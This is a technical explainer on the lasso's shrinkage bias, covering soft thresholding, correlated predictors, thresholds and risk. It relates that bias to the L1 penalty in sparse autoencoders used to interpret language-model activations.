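# Shrinkage bias in the lasso, its statistical remedies and their counterparts in sparse autoencoders

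## Sparse regression, sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

The lasso is a statistical method for fitting a linear model in which most coefficients are exactly zero. It adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to the least squares criterion. The penalty sets to zero the coefficients the model can do without and pulls the rest towards zero, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks trained to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can interpret. Early SAEs for language models used the lasso's penalty, so shrinkage made their outputs too small.

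### Least squares and the case for few coefficients

Linear regression models a response as a weighted sum of predictors plus noise, y = Xβ + ε. The vector y holds n measurements of the response, each column of the design matrix X holds the n values of one predictor, and β holds the p coefficients. Ordinary least squares estimates β by minimising ‖y − Xβ‖², the sum of squared differences between the measured and fitted values.

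If the same study were repeated many times with fresh noise, the estimates of any one coefficient would vary. Their variance measures how widely they scatter, their bias is the distance between their average and the true value, and their expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996), which introduced the lasso, gives two reasons for dissatisfaction with least squares. First, least squares estimates often have low bias but large variance, so shrinking some coefficients or setting them to zero can improve predictions overall. Second, an analyst with many predictors usually wants to know which few matter most. Least squares has a worse problem when there are more predictors than measurements, because infinitely many choices of β typically fit the data perfectly and the method gives no reason to prefer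 one.

The two standard remedies at the time were ridge regression and subset selection. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which makes the estimates more stable but sets none of them to zero. Subset selection keeps some predictors and drops the others, which gives an interpretable model, but Tibshirani objected that small changes in the data can produce a very different subset.

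### Why counting is hard and the L1 norm is not

The support of a coefficient vector β is the set of positions of its nonzero entries, and the L0 count, ‖β‖₀, is the size of that set. The most direct way to get a sparse model is to minimise the squared error over all β with ‖β‖₀ ≤ k. The obvious method is to try every subset of k variables, but with 4,000 candidate variables and k = 20 there are more than 10⁵³ subsets.

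Probably no fast algorithm can always find the sparsest β within a given error. *Variable Selection is Hard*, a 2014 paper on the limits of sparse regression, credits Natarajan (1995) with proving that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof starts from the puzzle of whether, given m items and a list of triplets of them, one can pick triplets that cover every item exactly once. Let y be a vector of m ones, and let each column of X have ones in the three positions of its triplet. Since each column's other entries are zero, a perfect fit needs at least m/3 nonzero coefficients, and a fit with exactly m/3 exists only if the puzzle has a solution. *Variable Selection is Hard* also shows that even a loose approximation is hard to find, where the algorithm may both use too many predictors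 and fit less accurately.

Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, in *NP-hardness of ℓ₀ minimization problems*, extended the result to nonnegative coefficients, which most SAEs use. They also proved it for the version with an L0 penalty, ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₀, when λ is below 3, and left larger values open. Multiplying y by a constant c has the same effect as dividing λ by c², though, which seems to extend the proof to those values.

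The L1 norm, ‖β‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. It rises steadily as a coefficient moves away from zero, whereas the L0 count jumps from 0 to 1. The L1 norm is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Adding it to the squared error gives another convex function, so any local minimum is a global one and standard solvers find it in polynomial time. However, this is a different problem from minimizing the squared error with an L0 penalty, and it can have a different solution. *A Risk Ratio Comparison of l₀ and l₁ Penalized Regression* (2015) compared the lasso with forward stepwise regression, a greedy method that adds one predictor at a time, on Natarajan's triplet construction. The greedy method always found the sparser solution.

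### The lasso and basis pursuit denoising

Tibshirani's lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") minimises ‖y − Xβ‖² subject to ‖β‖₁ ≤ t. *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression*, a review by Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008), gives the equivalent form in general use, which replaces the constraint with a penalty λ‖β‖₁. A tighter bound t corresponds to a larger λ.

The shape of the lasso's constraint explains why some coefficients are zero. With two coefficients, the constraint ‖β‖₁ ≤ t restricts them to a square whose corners lie on the axes. Points of equal squared error form ellipses around the least squares solution. The lasso solution is the point where these ellipses, as they grow, first touch the square. That point is often a corner, where one coefficient is zero. Ridge regression restricts the coefficients to a disc, which has no corners, so it rarely sets a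 coefficient to zero.

Tibshirani's example used eight clinical measurements to predict prostate specific antigen in men awaiting surgery. With its bound set by a form of cross-validation, the lasso kept three of them: cancer volume, prostate weight and seminal vesicle invasion. Best subset selection kept the same three, but its coefficients tended to be larger than in the full least squares fit, while the lasso's were smaller.

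Signal processing arrived at the same objective from another side. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, an article that first appeared in 1998, set out to write a signal as a sum of simple waveforms such as sinusoids and wavelets. Following Mallat and Zhang, they called the collection of waveforms a dictionary and each waveform in it an atom. A dictionary with more atoms than the signal has samples is overcomplete, and a signal then has many exact decompositions. For noisy signals they proposed basis pursuit denoising, which minimises

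½‖y − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁,

where the columns of Φ are the atoms and α holds the coefficients. Apart from the letters and the factor of ½ this is the penalised lasso. The emphasis is different, since a statistician of the 1990s typically had more measurements than predictors, while Chen and colleagues worked with signals of 8,192 samples and dictionaries more than ten times as large.

They also gave a warning that applies to SAEs. Building a signal from atoms is different from measuring how strongly each atom correlates with it. In an overcomplete dictionary the atoms overlap, so a signal made from a single atom correlates with many others. The correlations therefore cannot serve as the coefficients, and finding the coefficients requires solving the optimisation problem.

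### Every input as its own regression

Sparse coding is this problem under a third name, with the roles turned round. The response is now a single input x, a vector with d entries, such as a patch of an image or the activations of d neurons at one word of a text. The dictionary D takes the place of the design matrix, and the code z holds the coefficients:

minimise over z: ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

In sparse coding, the d entries of the input x correspond to the measurements in a regression, and the atoms correspond to the predictors. Each input gets its own regression on the same design matrix, which produces a separate code for each input, whereas a statistician fits one β to a whole data set. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) credits Olshausen and Field (1996) with the idea of representing an input by features that are mostly zero.

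Dictionary learning also differs from regression, where the predictors are collected data, because both D and the codes are unknown. An algorithm has to find atoms that allow sparse codes across a whole collection of inputs. Classical algorithms alternate between computing codes for many samples and updating the dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives K-SVD as an example.

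Interpretability researchers took up the method because single neurons in a language model tend to respond in several unrelated contexts. One hypothesised cause, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. If this is right, the directions form an overcomplete dictionary, and only a few are active on any one input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) searched for such directions in a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's announcement of the paper, the layer they studied had 512 neurons, and they found more than 4,000 features. Finding which features are active on an input is then a regression with 512 measurements and more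 than 4,000 candidate predictors.

### The autoencoder as a one-pass shortcut

Solving a lasso for every word of a training text is expensive. An SAE replaces the solver with a function that computes the code in one pass. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the baseline design, which has an encoder and a decoder:

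z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), x̂ = Dz + b.

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The entries of z are the latent activations, one for each atom. Training uses gradient descent to adjust the encoder matrix W, the decoder matrix D and the offset vectors b and c to lower the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a multiple of ‖z‖₁, averaged over a large set of inputs. The activations cannot be negative, so ‖z‖₁ is their sum.

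The form of the encoder is less arbitrary than it looks. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive it from the proximal gradient method, a standard iterative solver for the lasso. Start from z = 0 with D fixed. The direction in which the squared error falls fastest is Dᵀ(x − b), the list of correlations between the atoms and the centred input. Take a step of size 1 in that direction, subtract λ from every entry to account for the penalty, and set whatever is negative to zero. The result is

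z = max(Dᵀ(x − b) − λ, 0).

More steps of a suitable size would approach the exact sparse code. An SAE takes only this step and compensates by learning its encoder. A freely learned matrix W replaces Dᵀ, and the offset c can absorb the constants.

The single step can activate an atom that the exact lasso solution leaves at zero. Suppose two atoms of length 1 have an inner product of 0.8, x is the first atom, b = 0 and λ = 0.1. The step gives activations of 0.9 and 0.7, while the exact lasso solution is 0.9 and 0. After the first atom's contribution is subtracted, the remainder of x has an inner product of only 0.08 with the second atom, which is below λ. Training can correct this by making the second row of W less sensitive to the first atom, but it cannot do so perfectly for every pair when 4,000 atoms share 512 dimensions.

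Recent papers describe the relation in the same way. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the lasso and the SAE loss side by side and describe SAE training as learning an amortised approximation to the lasso's solution. "Amortised" means that after one long training run, the encoder can approximate the solution for each later input with little computation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines SAEs in much the same way and notes the drawback that the encoder may not return the exact sparse code. Newer designs change the ReLU or the penalty, often to avoid shrinkage, but keep the linear decoder.

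Training the dictionary allows the L1 penalty to be reduced by rescaling alone, which is not possible in ordinary regression. Doubling an atom's length and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that atom's contribution to the penalty. Repeating this would drive the L1 norm towards zero without making any latent inactive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, following Bricken and colleagues, therefore fix every column of D at length 1. Alternatively, the lengths can vary if each activation is multiplied by the length of its atom inside the penalty. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the two versions have the same optimal solutions up to scaling.

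### Matching terms

| Statistics | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| Response y | Input x, a vector of network activations |
| One measurement | One entry of x |
| Design matrix X | Dictionary D, the decoder matrix |
| Predictor (a column of X) | Atom, or feature direction |
| Coefficient βⱼ | Latent activation zⱼ |
| Support, or active set | The latents active on this input |
| Number of nonzero coefficients | L0, usually averaged over inputs |
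| Intercept | Decoder offset b, shared by all inputs |
| Standardised predictors | Atoms of length 1 |
| Solving the lasso | Running the encoder |

In statistics x usually stands for the predictors, but here it is the response. In machine learning, "bias" is also the usual name for offsets such as b and c, which are unrelated to an estimator's bias. From here on, "bias" has only its statistical sense.

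### One scale for the penalty

Papers write the loss in different ways, and a penalty strength from one of them means something else in another. From here on, λ always refers to

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

with atoms of length 1 and with any offset b already subtracted from x. Multiplying a whole loss by a positive constant leaves its minimum where it was. To convert a loss, multiply it until the squared error carries the factor ½, then read off the number in front of ‖z‖₁. Below, α is the coefficient as the loss states it and d is the number of entries in x.

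| Loss as written | Multiply by | λ |
|---|---|---|
| ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁ | 1/2 | α/2 |
| ‖x − x̂‖² + 2α‖z‖₁ | 1/2 | α |
| (1/d)‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁ | d/2 | αd/2 |
| (1/2d)‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁ | d | αd |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the form in the top row, and Dorrell uses the form in the second. Code that calls a built-in mean squared error function produces the form in the third row, where the coefficient differs greatly from λ. With d = 512, for example, a coefficient of 0.001 corresponds to λ = 0.256. Averaging over a batch of inputs needs no correction because it affects both terms equally.

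Missing a factor of ½ in the conversion can stop a latent from ever switching on, as an example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues shows. An SAE with a single latent has to reconstruct the number 1, with α = 1 and no ½ in the loss. The loss (1 − z)² + z has its minimum at z = ½, as does the correctly converted loss, ½(1 − z)² + ½z. If α were left at 1 in the conversion, the loss would be ½(1 − z)² + z, which has its minimum at z = 0.

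The effect of λ also depends on the length of the inputs. If every x becomes c times as long, λ must grow by the same factor to keep the same latents active. Chaudhry and colleagues rescale each language-model activation vector to length 1 before training. A λ of 0.256 is a heavy penalty at that length but would be a light one for vectors of length 50.

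## How the L1 penalty makes nonzero coefficients too small

The exact zeros and the shrinkage that the L1 penalty produces have the same cause, which is already visible with a single coefficient. Suppose the dictionary holds one atom d of length 1, and let u = dᵀx be its inner product with the input. The squared error alone is smallest at z = u, so u is the least squares coefficient, or raw coefficient for short. Up to a constant that does not depend on z, the penalised problem is to minimise

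½(u − z)² + λ|z|.

### Soft thresholding from the slope

At the bottom of a smooth curve the slope is zero. Here the squared error contributes a slope of z − u. The penalty contributes λ when z is positive and −λ when z is negative, and at z = 0 it has a kink. That leaves three cases:

- If z is positive, z − u + λ = 0, so z = u − λ. This is positive only when u > λ.
- If z is negative, z − u − λ = 0, so z = u + λ. This is negative only when u < −λ.
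- At z = 0 the slope is −u − λ just to the left and −u + λ just to the right. Zero is the minimum when the curve does not rise before it or fall after it, which means −λ ≤ u ≤ λ.

Together they give soft thresholding:

z = sign(u) · max(|u| − λ, 0).

The L1 penalty shrinks every coefficient that stays nonzero by the same amount, λ. The penalty has slope λ at every positive u, while the slope of the squared error depends only on the gap between the raw coefficient z and the penalized coefficient u. The two slopes cancel when that gap is λ. With λ = 1, a raw coefficient of 2 shrinks to 1, a loss of 50%, while a raw coefficient of 200 shrinks to 199, a loss of 0.5%.

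Ridge regression behaves differently because its penalty gets steeper as the coefficient grows. *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, a set of lecture notes by Ryan Tibshirani, shows that minimising ½(u − z)² + λz² gives z = u/(1 + 2λ). Every coefficient shrinks by the same proportion, so large coefficients shrink by the largest amounts. A nonzero u, however small, never gives a zero coefficient, because the penalty's slope, 2λz, falls to zero as z does.

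The L1 penalty produces exact zeros because its slope is positive right next to zero, and that slope stays the same however large the coefficient is. In *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, Fan and Li (2001) put the lasso in a family of penalties proportional to |z|^q. Penalties with q above 1 give no exact zeros, while those with q below 1 give estimates that can jump when the data change slightly. Only q = 1 gives exact zeros without jumps, but it also shifts every nonzero estimate toward zero by λ.

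### Orthonormal atoms and the running example

Several atoms are no harder if they are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all are at right angles. Then DᵀD is the identity matrix, and expanding the squared error gives

½‖x − Dz‖² = ½‖u − z‖² + constant, where u = Dᵀx.

When the atoms are orthonormal, the squared error and the L1 norm are both sums over the coefficients, up to a constant, so the problem splits into one small problem per atom. The solution is to soft-threshold each raw coefficient separately. Robert Tibshirani derived this result for the lasso in 1996 and noted that Donoho and Johnstone had already proposed the same rule for denoising wavelet coefficients.

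For four orthonormal atoms with raw coefficients 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3, the lasso with λ = 1 gives coefficients of 4, 1, 0 and 0. The last column shows ridge regression with its penalty chosen so that the largest coefficient is also 4.

| Raw coefficient | Lasso, λ = 1 | Amount lost | Share lost | Ridge, λ = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 100% | 0.64 |
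| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.24 |

The lasso also changes the ratios between the coefficients that remain nonzero. The first raw coefficient is 2.5 times the second, but after thresholding it is 4 times the second. Multiplying all the lasso estimates by a constant therefore cannot correct these ratios, whereas multiplying the ridge estimates by 1.25 would restore all four raw values.

### Why more data does not help by itself

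In a regression, u is the least-squares estimate, which equals the true coefficient β plus noise that averages to zero. It is therefore unbiased, whereas the lasso's estimate of a large coefficient is too small by about λ on average. For orthonormal predictors, the lecture slides *Adaptive lasso, MCP, and SCAD* (Breheny, 2025) give the typical error as about |β| when |β| is between 0 and λ, and about λ when it is larger. These values are approximate. For example, when β is exactly λ, u is above λ half the time, so the average lasso estimate is slightly above zero.

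Breheny also warns that the bias need not disappear as the number of measurements n grows. The slides divide the squared error by n,

(1/2n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁,

and scale each predictor so that its squared entries average 1. More measurements make the raw coefficient more precise, since the standard deviation of its noise falls like 1/√n. The threshold stays where it was. If the true coefficient is 5 and λ = 1, the estimate settles ever more tightly around 4.

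Multiplying the whole loss by n gives the convention used here, with a penalty strength of nλ. The bias therefore stays constant if the penalty grows in proportion to n, and goes to zero if the penalty grows more slowly. But an analyst cannot drop the penalty, because it also has to keep pure-noise coefficients below the threshold.

Even a very large training set does not remove the shrinkage in an SAE. More text adds more regressions, one for each input, but each still has only d measurements.

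### Nonnegative codes and the ReLU

Most SAEs do not allow negative activations, which removes the second of the three cases. What remains is

z = max(u − λ, 0) = ReLU(u − λ),

a ReLU with a negative offset. *Deeply-Sparse Signal rePresentations (DS²P)* (2018) derives this from the one-dimensional problem and writes the signed rule as a difference of two ReLUs, ReLU(u − λ) − ReLU(−u − λ). *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) makes the matching point about dictionaries: any signed code over D can be rewritten as a nonnegative code over a dictionary that contains every atom and its negative. Nonnegativity thus costs extra atoms, and it has no effect on the amount of shrinkage. Zhu and colleagues object to it for a different reason, which is that it splits a pair of opposites such as male and female into two separate features.

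In the running example, an offset of −1 keeps the latents for 0.8 and 0.3 at zero, but it also subtracts 1 from the latents for 5 and 2. A trained encoder has its own offsets and weights, so in principle it could compute something else. In Zhu and colleagues' derivation, λ appears both in the encoder and in the training loss, and they note that the two values can differ in practice. The λ in the loss causes the shrinkage. With orthonormal atoms, the loss on each input is lowest at ReLU(u − λ), and a ReLU encoder can compute this function exactly, so training moves the encoder toward it.

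Taking away the encoder's offset would change the form of the shrinkage without getting rid of it. Suppose a latent could only multiply its raw coefficient by a learned weight w, and that the raw coefficient is 5 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half. With λ = 1 the average loss is lowest at

w = 1 − λ · mean(u)/mean(u²) = 1 − 3.5/14.5 ≈ 0.76.

The activations would be about 3.8 and 1.5 instead of 4 and 1. An encoder that cannot subtract a constant shrinks activations in proportion to their size, as ridge regression does with coefficients.

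### Correlated atoms

Orthonormal atoms are impossible in an overcomplete dictionary, since d dimensions have room for only d directions at right angles. The slope condition still applies. Let S be the support of the lasso solution, D_S the matrix of its atoms and s the list of signs of its coefficients. Setting the slope for each active coefficient to zero gives

D_Sᵀ(x − D_S z_S) = λs.

The residual, the part of the input left after reconstruction, has an inner product of λ or −λ with every active atom and between −λ and λ with every inactive one. Least squares would make the inner products with the active atoms zero. The lasso leaves them nonzero, so slightly increasing the magnitude of any active coefficient would still reduce the reconstruction error.

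Write G = D_SᵀD_S for the Gram matrix, which holds the inner products between active atoms. Its diagonal entries are 1, and its other entries are the correlations between the atoms. Solving for z_S gives

z_S = G⁻¹D_Sᵀx − λG⁻¹s.

The first term is the least squares solution on the same support, and the second is the bias. For orthonormal atoms, G is the identity and each coefficient shrinks in magnitude by λ, as before. Given S and s, the formula gives the exact difference between the lasso and least squares coefficients, but it cannot be used to find the lasso solution because S and s must already be known.

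It does require G to be invertible. Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, reviews the proof that G is invertible and the solution is unique with probability one when the dictionary's entries come from a continuous distribution, regardless of the number of atoms. Otherwise the solution may not be unique. In one of his examples, with five measurements, ten predictors and λ = 1, two algorithms returned different solutions, one with four nonzero coefficients and one with three. All solutions to a given problem have the same reconstruction and, for positive λ, the same L1 norm.

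#### Two atoms lose the same amount

If two active atoms have correlation ρ and positive coefficients, both entries of G⁻¹s equal 1/(1 + ρ), so the lasso shrinks each coefficient by λ/(1 + ρ). For example, if the least squares coefficients are 5 and 2, λ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the lasso shrinks each by 0.625, to 4.375 and 1.375.

Positive correlation between the atoms reduces the shrinkage of each coefficient. Lowering both coefficients by δ leaves part of the input unexplained, and the inner product of this remainder with each atom is δ(1 + ρ), where δρ comes from the other atom. The inner product therefore reaches λ at a smaller δ than it would for a single atom. Negative correlation has the opposite effect, and at ρ = −0.5 each coefficient shrinks by 2λ.

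In his 1996 paper, Robert Tibshirani generated 100 noiseless data points from y = 6x₁ + 3x₂, with correlations ρ between the predictors from 0 to 0.90, and tightened the bound on the L1 norm. The lasso estimates followed the same path at every correlation, while the ridge estimates followed a different path for each. Both lasso coefficients shrink by equal amounts, so the first stays 3 above the second until the second reaches zero, regardless of ρ. However, ρ does change how far along the path a given λ moves the estimates.

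With three or more correlated predictors, the losses are no longer equal. In his prostate cancer data, least squares on the three selected predictors (cancer volume, prostate weight and seminal vesicle invasion) gave coefficients of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.28, while the lasso gave 0.56, 0.10 and 0.16. The losses were 0.09, 0.15 and 0.12, whereas uncorrelated predictors on the same scale would all have lost the same amount. The lasso removed 60% of the coefficient for prostate weight but only 14% of the one for cancer volume.

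#### A coefficient can also rise

With three active atoms one of the coefficients can come out too large. Let the first two atoms be at right angles and let the third have a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Then

G = [1, 0, 0.6; 0, 1, 0.6; 0.6, 0.6, 1],

with semicolons between the rows. If all three coefficients are positive, G⁻¹s = (10/7, 10/7, −5/7). The first two coefficients each lose 1.43λ and the third gains 0.71λ. With least squares coefficients of 5, 2 and 0.8 and λ = 1, the lasso returns 3.57, 0.57 and 1.51. With orthonormal atoms soft thresholding removed the 0.8 altogether. Here the coefficient survives and nearly doubles.

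This happens because the third atom points partly along each of the other two, so it can replace part of both with a smaller L1 norm. Raising its coefficient by δ and lowering each of the others by 0.6δ reduces the L1 norm by 1.2δ − δ = 0.2δ. The reconstruction changes by a vector of squared length (1 − 0.36 − 0.36)δ² = 0.28δ². Increasing δ further stops helping when the added error matches the reduction in the penalty, at 0.28δ = 0.2λ, or δ = 0.71λ. The first two coefficients therefore shrink by 0.6 × 0.71λ = 0.43λ each, on top of the λ they would have lost anyway.

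The same calculation gives a general rule for positive coefficients. Least squares finds the weighted sum of the other active atoms that best approximates a given active atom. The penalty raises that atom's coefficient if the weights add up to more than 1 and lowers it if they add up to less than 1. In the example, the weights are 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, so the coefficient rises. With only two active atoms, the penalty can't raise either coefficient, because the single weight is ρ, which is below 1.

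Lasso coefficients therefore do not always fall steadily as λ increases, as Robert Tibshirani noted in 1996. In the example, the third coefficient rises from 0.8 at λ = 0 to 1.8 at λ = 1.4, where the second coefficient reaches zero. The third coefficient then falls to zero at λ = 4.28. Tibshirani also showed that with more than two correlated predictors, a lasso coefficient can have the opposite sign to its least squares counterpart. If the third least squares coefficient in the example were −0.3 instead of 0.8, the lasso coefficient at λ = 1 would be −0.3 + 0.71 = 0.41.

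The L1 penalty does not necessarily shrink every active latent in an SAE, because the dictionary contains many overlapping atoms. When the penalty reduces some activations, it can make the activation of an overlapping latent too large, so a large activation may be partly an effect of the penalty.

### The code and its reconstruction always shrink

Two totals do always fall, however the atoms are correlated. The first is the L1 norm of the code, for which Ryan Tibshirani's lecture notes give a short proof. Let b be the least squares solution on the lasso's support. Since s holds the signs of the lasso coefficients,

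‖z‖₁ = sᵀz_S = sᵀb − λsᵀG⁻¹s.

Every entry of s is 1 or −1, so sᵀb is at most ‖b‖₁. The matrix G⁻¹ is positive definite, so sᵀG⁻¹s is positive for any nonzero s. Therefore ‖z‖₁ < ‖b‖₁. In the three-atom example, the L1 norm falls from 7.8 to 5.66, even though the absolute value of one coefficient increases.

The second total is the length of the reconstruction, x̂ = Dz. Multiply the slope condition by the coefficients and add up. The result is an identity that Tibshirani and Taylor (2011), in *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems*, use in a proof of their own:

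x̂ᵀ(x − x̂) = λ‖z‖₁.

For least squares this inner product is zero, since the residual is at right angles to the fit. For the lasso it is positive, so some of what remains of the input still points along the reconstruction. Now let x* = D_S b be the least squares reconstruction on the same support. The difference x − x* is at right angles to every active atom, so x* can replace x in the identity:

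x̂ᵀx* = ‖x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. If the reconstruction is not zero, dividing by ‖x̂‖ gives

‖x*‖ ≥ ‖x̂‖ + λ‖z‖₁/‖x̂‖.

The lasso's reconstruction is therefore always shorter than the least squares one. If the atoms have length 1, it is shorter by at least λ, because a weighted sum of unit vectors cannot be longer than the sum of the absolute weights (‖x̂‖ ≤ ‖z‖₁). With a single active atom, it is shorter by exactly λ. In the running example, the length falls from √29 ≈ 5.39 to √17 ≈ 4.12, a loss of 1.26. In the three-atom example, it falls from 6.03 to 4.79.

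Tibshirani and Taylor's own result implies a weaker version. They prove that the lasso's reconstruction equals x minus its projection onto a certain convex set, and that this operation never moves two inputs further apart. Comparing any x with the zero vector, whose reconstruction is zero, shows that ‖x̂‖ ≤ ‖x‖. Their argument does not require the Gram matrix to be invertible.

The length of an SAE's reconstruction is easy to measure but is an imperfect gauge of shrinkage. Even the least squares reconstruction x* is usually shorter than the input x, because a few atoms cannot reproduce the whole input. Chaudhry and colleagues found signs of both shrinkage and this incomplete reconstruction in experiments on Pythia-70M, a small language model. SAEs with a plain L1 penalty lost up to about 25% of magnitude when around 22 latents were active per input. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this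 to correlated features, which require a large penalty to keep spurious latents out. But a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and has no L1 penalty, also fell short of full magnitude, scoring 0.954 with 128 active latents. A deficit of a few percent is therefore weak evidence of L1 shrinkage, while one of 25% is harder to explain without it.

### The loss in SAE units

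SAE code often averages the squared error over the d entries of the input, and the loss is then

‖x − x̂‖²/d + c‖z‖₁,

where c is the penalty coefficient and not the encoder's offset. This corresponds to λ = cd/2 on the scale set out earlier. A latent that is active alone, or at right angles to the other active ones, with raw activation g therefore has the value

z = g − cd/2.

The penalty lowers the latent's activation by cd/2, and the latent stays off if g is below cd/2. With d = 512 and c = 0.002, the reduction is 0.512, which changes the activations in the running example from 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3 to 4.488, 1.488, 0.288 and 0. The largest activation shrinks by 10% and the third largest by 64%.

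In this idealised case, the size of the shift does not depend on how often the latent fires. A feature present on one input in a thousand contributes a thousandth as much to both the average error and the average penalty as one that is always present, so the two still balance at the same shift.

The effect of c depends on the model's width. Llama 3.1 8B, the larger of the two language models in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments, has activation vectors with 4,096 entries. At c = 0.002 the shift would be 4.096, eight times as large as at a width of 512. If individual entries were of similar size in both models, the norm of the activation vectors would be only √8 ≈ 2.8 times as large. The same c would then remove about 2.8 times as large a share of each activation, so a value tuned on a narrow model is too strong for a wide one unless scaled down.

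## What shrinkage costs and what it buys

The penalty λ has to be large enough to keep noise out of the model. If p orthonormal predictors have raw coefficients with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ, and most of the true coefficients are zero, then most of the raw coefficients are pure noise. The threshold has to exceed nearly all of these noise values, and the largest may be several times σ.

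### The universal threshold

Donoho and Johnstone, in *Ideal Spatial Adaptation by Wavelet Shrinkage* (1994), proposed the universal threshold

λ = σ√(2 log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. To see where it comes from, set σ = 1. The normal density at this λ is 1/(p√(2π)), and the probability of landing beyond λ on either side is slightly less than that density divided by λ. Among p pure-noise coefficients, the expected number that pass the threshold is therefore a little under 0.8/λ, which falls slowly to zero as p grows.

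For p = 1000, the threshold is 3.72. On average, 0.2 noise coefficients exceed it, and about four times in five none do. With λ = 2, an average of more than 45 would exceed the threshold.

The lasso then subtracts 3.72 from every true coefficient that survives, an amount that depends only on the noise and the number of candidates.

### The risk of soft and hard thresholding

Hard thresholding uses the same cut-off but leaves the surviving coefficients unchanged. Donoho and Johnstone judged thresholding rules by their risk, the expected squared error of the estimate. For a coefficient far above the threshold the risk is easy to work out. The error of hard thresholding is just the noise, so its risk is 1. The error of soft thresholding is the noise minus λ, so its risk is 1 + λ² = 14.8. The exact formulas with λ = 3.72 give these values:

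| True coefficient | Least squares | Soft thresholding | Hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.94 | 4.03 |
| 3.72 | 1 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 14.8 | 1.0 |

When the true coefficient is zero, both rules have far lower risk than least squares. Soft thresholding is the better of the two because it shrinks the rare noise value that exceeds the threshold to nearly zero. When the true coefficient equals the threshold, both rules set the estimate to zero half the time, which gives a squared error of 13.8. The other half of the time, hard thresholding returns roughly the right value, while soft thresholding returns a value not much above zero. Hard thresholding has the lower risk once the true coefficient exceeds about 2.3. For large coefficients its risk falls back to 1, while that of soft thresholding stays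 near 14.8.

The risk of soft thresholding is bounded relative to the oracle risk, which is the risk an analyst would have if they knew which coefficients were larger than the noise, kept those and dropped the rest. Donoho and Johnstone proved that the total risk of soft thresholding is at most (1 + 2 log p) times the sum of the oracle risk and one. For p = 1000, that factor is again 14.8.

### Tuning λ for prediction

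A smaller λ reduces the bias but lets more noise through. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 true coefficients equal 10 and the rest are zero. The expected total squared error is 1,000 for least squares, 148 for soft thresholding at the universal threshold and 13 for hard thresholding. Nearly all of the 148 comes from shrinking the ten nonzero coefficients. The best λ for soft thresholding is about 1.95, which reduces the total to 61, but about 51 of the zero coefficients then get nonzero estimates.

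Cross-validation estimates the prediction error on held-out data, so an analyst who uses it to choose λ is aiming for the smaller value. Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, worked out how often this gives the right model. In their simplest case, only one of d orthonormal predictors has a nonzero coefficient, and the analyst chooses the λ that minimises the true squared error. The lasso then finds the right model with probability 1/(2d), however many measurements there are.

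The reason is that shrinkage can improve the estimate of the one true coefficient only when noise has made it too large, which happens half the time. The ideal λ then exactly cancels the noise. It also removes the other predictors if the noise in each of them is smaller than the noise in the true one, which has probability 1/d. Otherwise, either a smaller λ predicts better but lets in at least one false variable, or the noise is so large that no λ selects the right model.

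In simulations by Leng and colleagues, with two or four predictors, the lasso chose the right model in 9% to 27% of runs. Increasing the number of measurements from 40 to 4,000 did not help. But the lasso's squared error was 46% to 67% of the least squares error, so it predicted well. Leng and colleagues say that their result is not a criticism of the lasso, and that its mistakes tend to be extra variables rather than missing ones. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) reports a similar proof by Meinshausen and Bühlmann that the best λ for prediction lets many noise variables into the model.

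These results support Fan and Li's conjecture that the lasso lacks the oracle property, which means finding the right support in large samples and estimating its coefficients as well as if the analyst had known it in advance. With orthonormal predictors, the lasso can find the right support if λ is larger, but its estimates are then more biased. According to *Sorted Concave Penalized Regression*, the best error rates for prediction and estimation require a λ below the level needed for selection, and the right value depends on the number of true coefficients, which the analyst usually does not know. Hagiwara (2018) notes in *On an improvement of LASSO by scaling* that the lasso's bias is greatest where its models are sparsest, so cross-validation can reject a good sparse model because its coefficients are too small.

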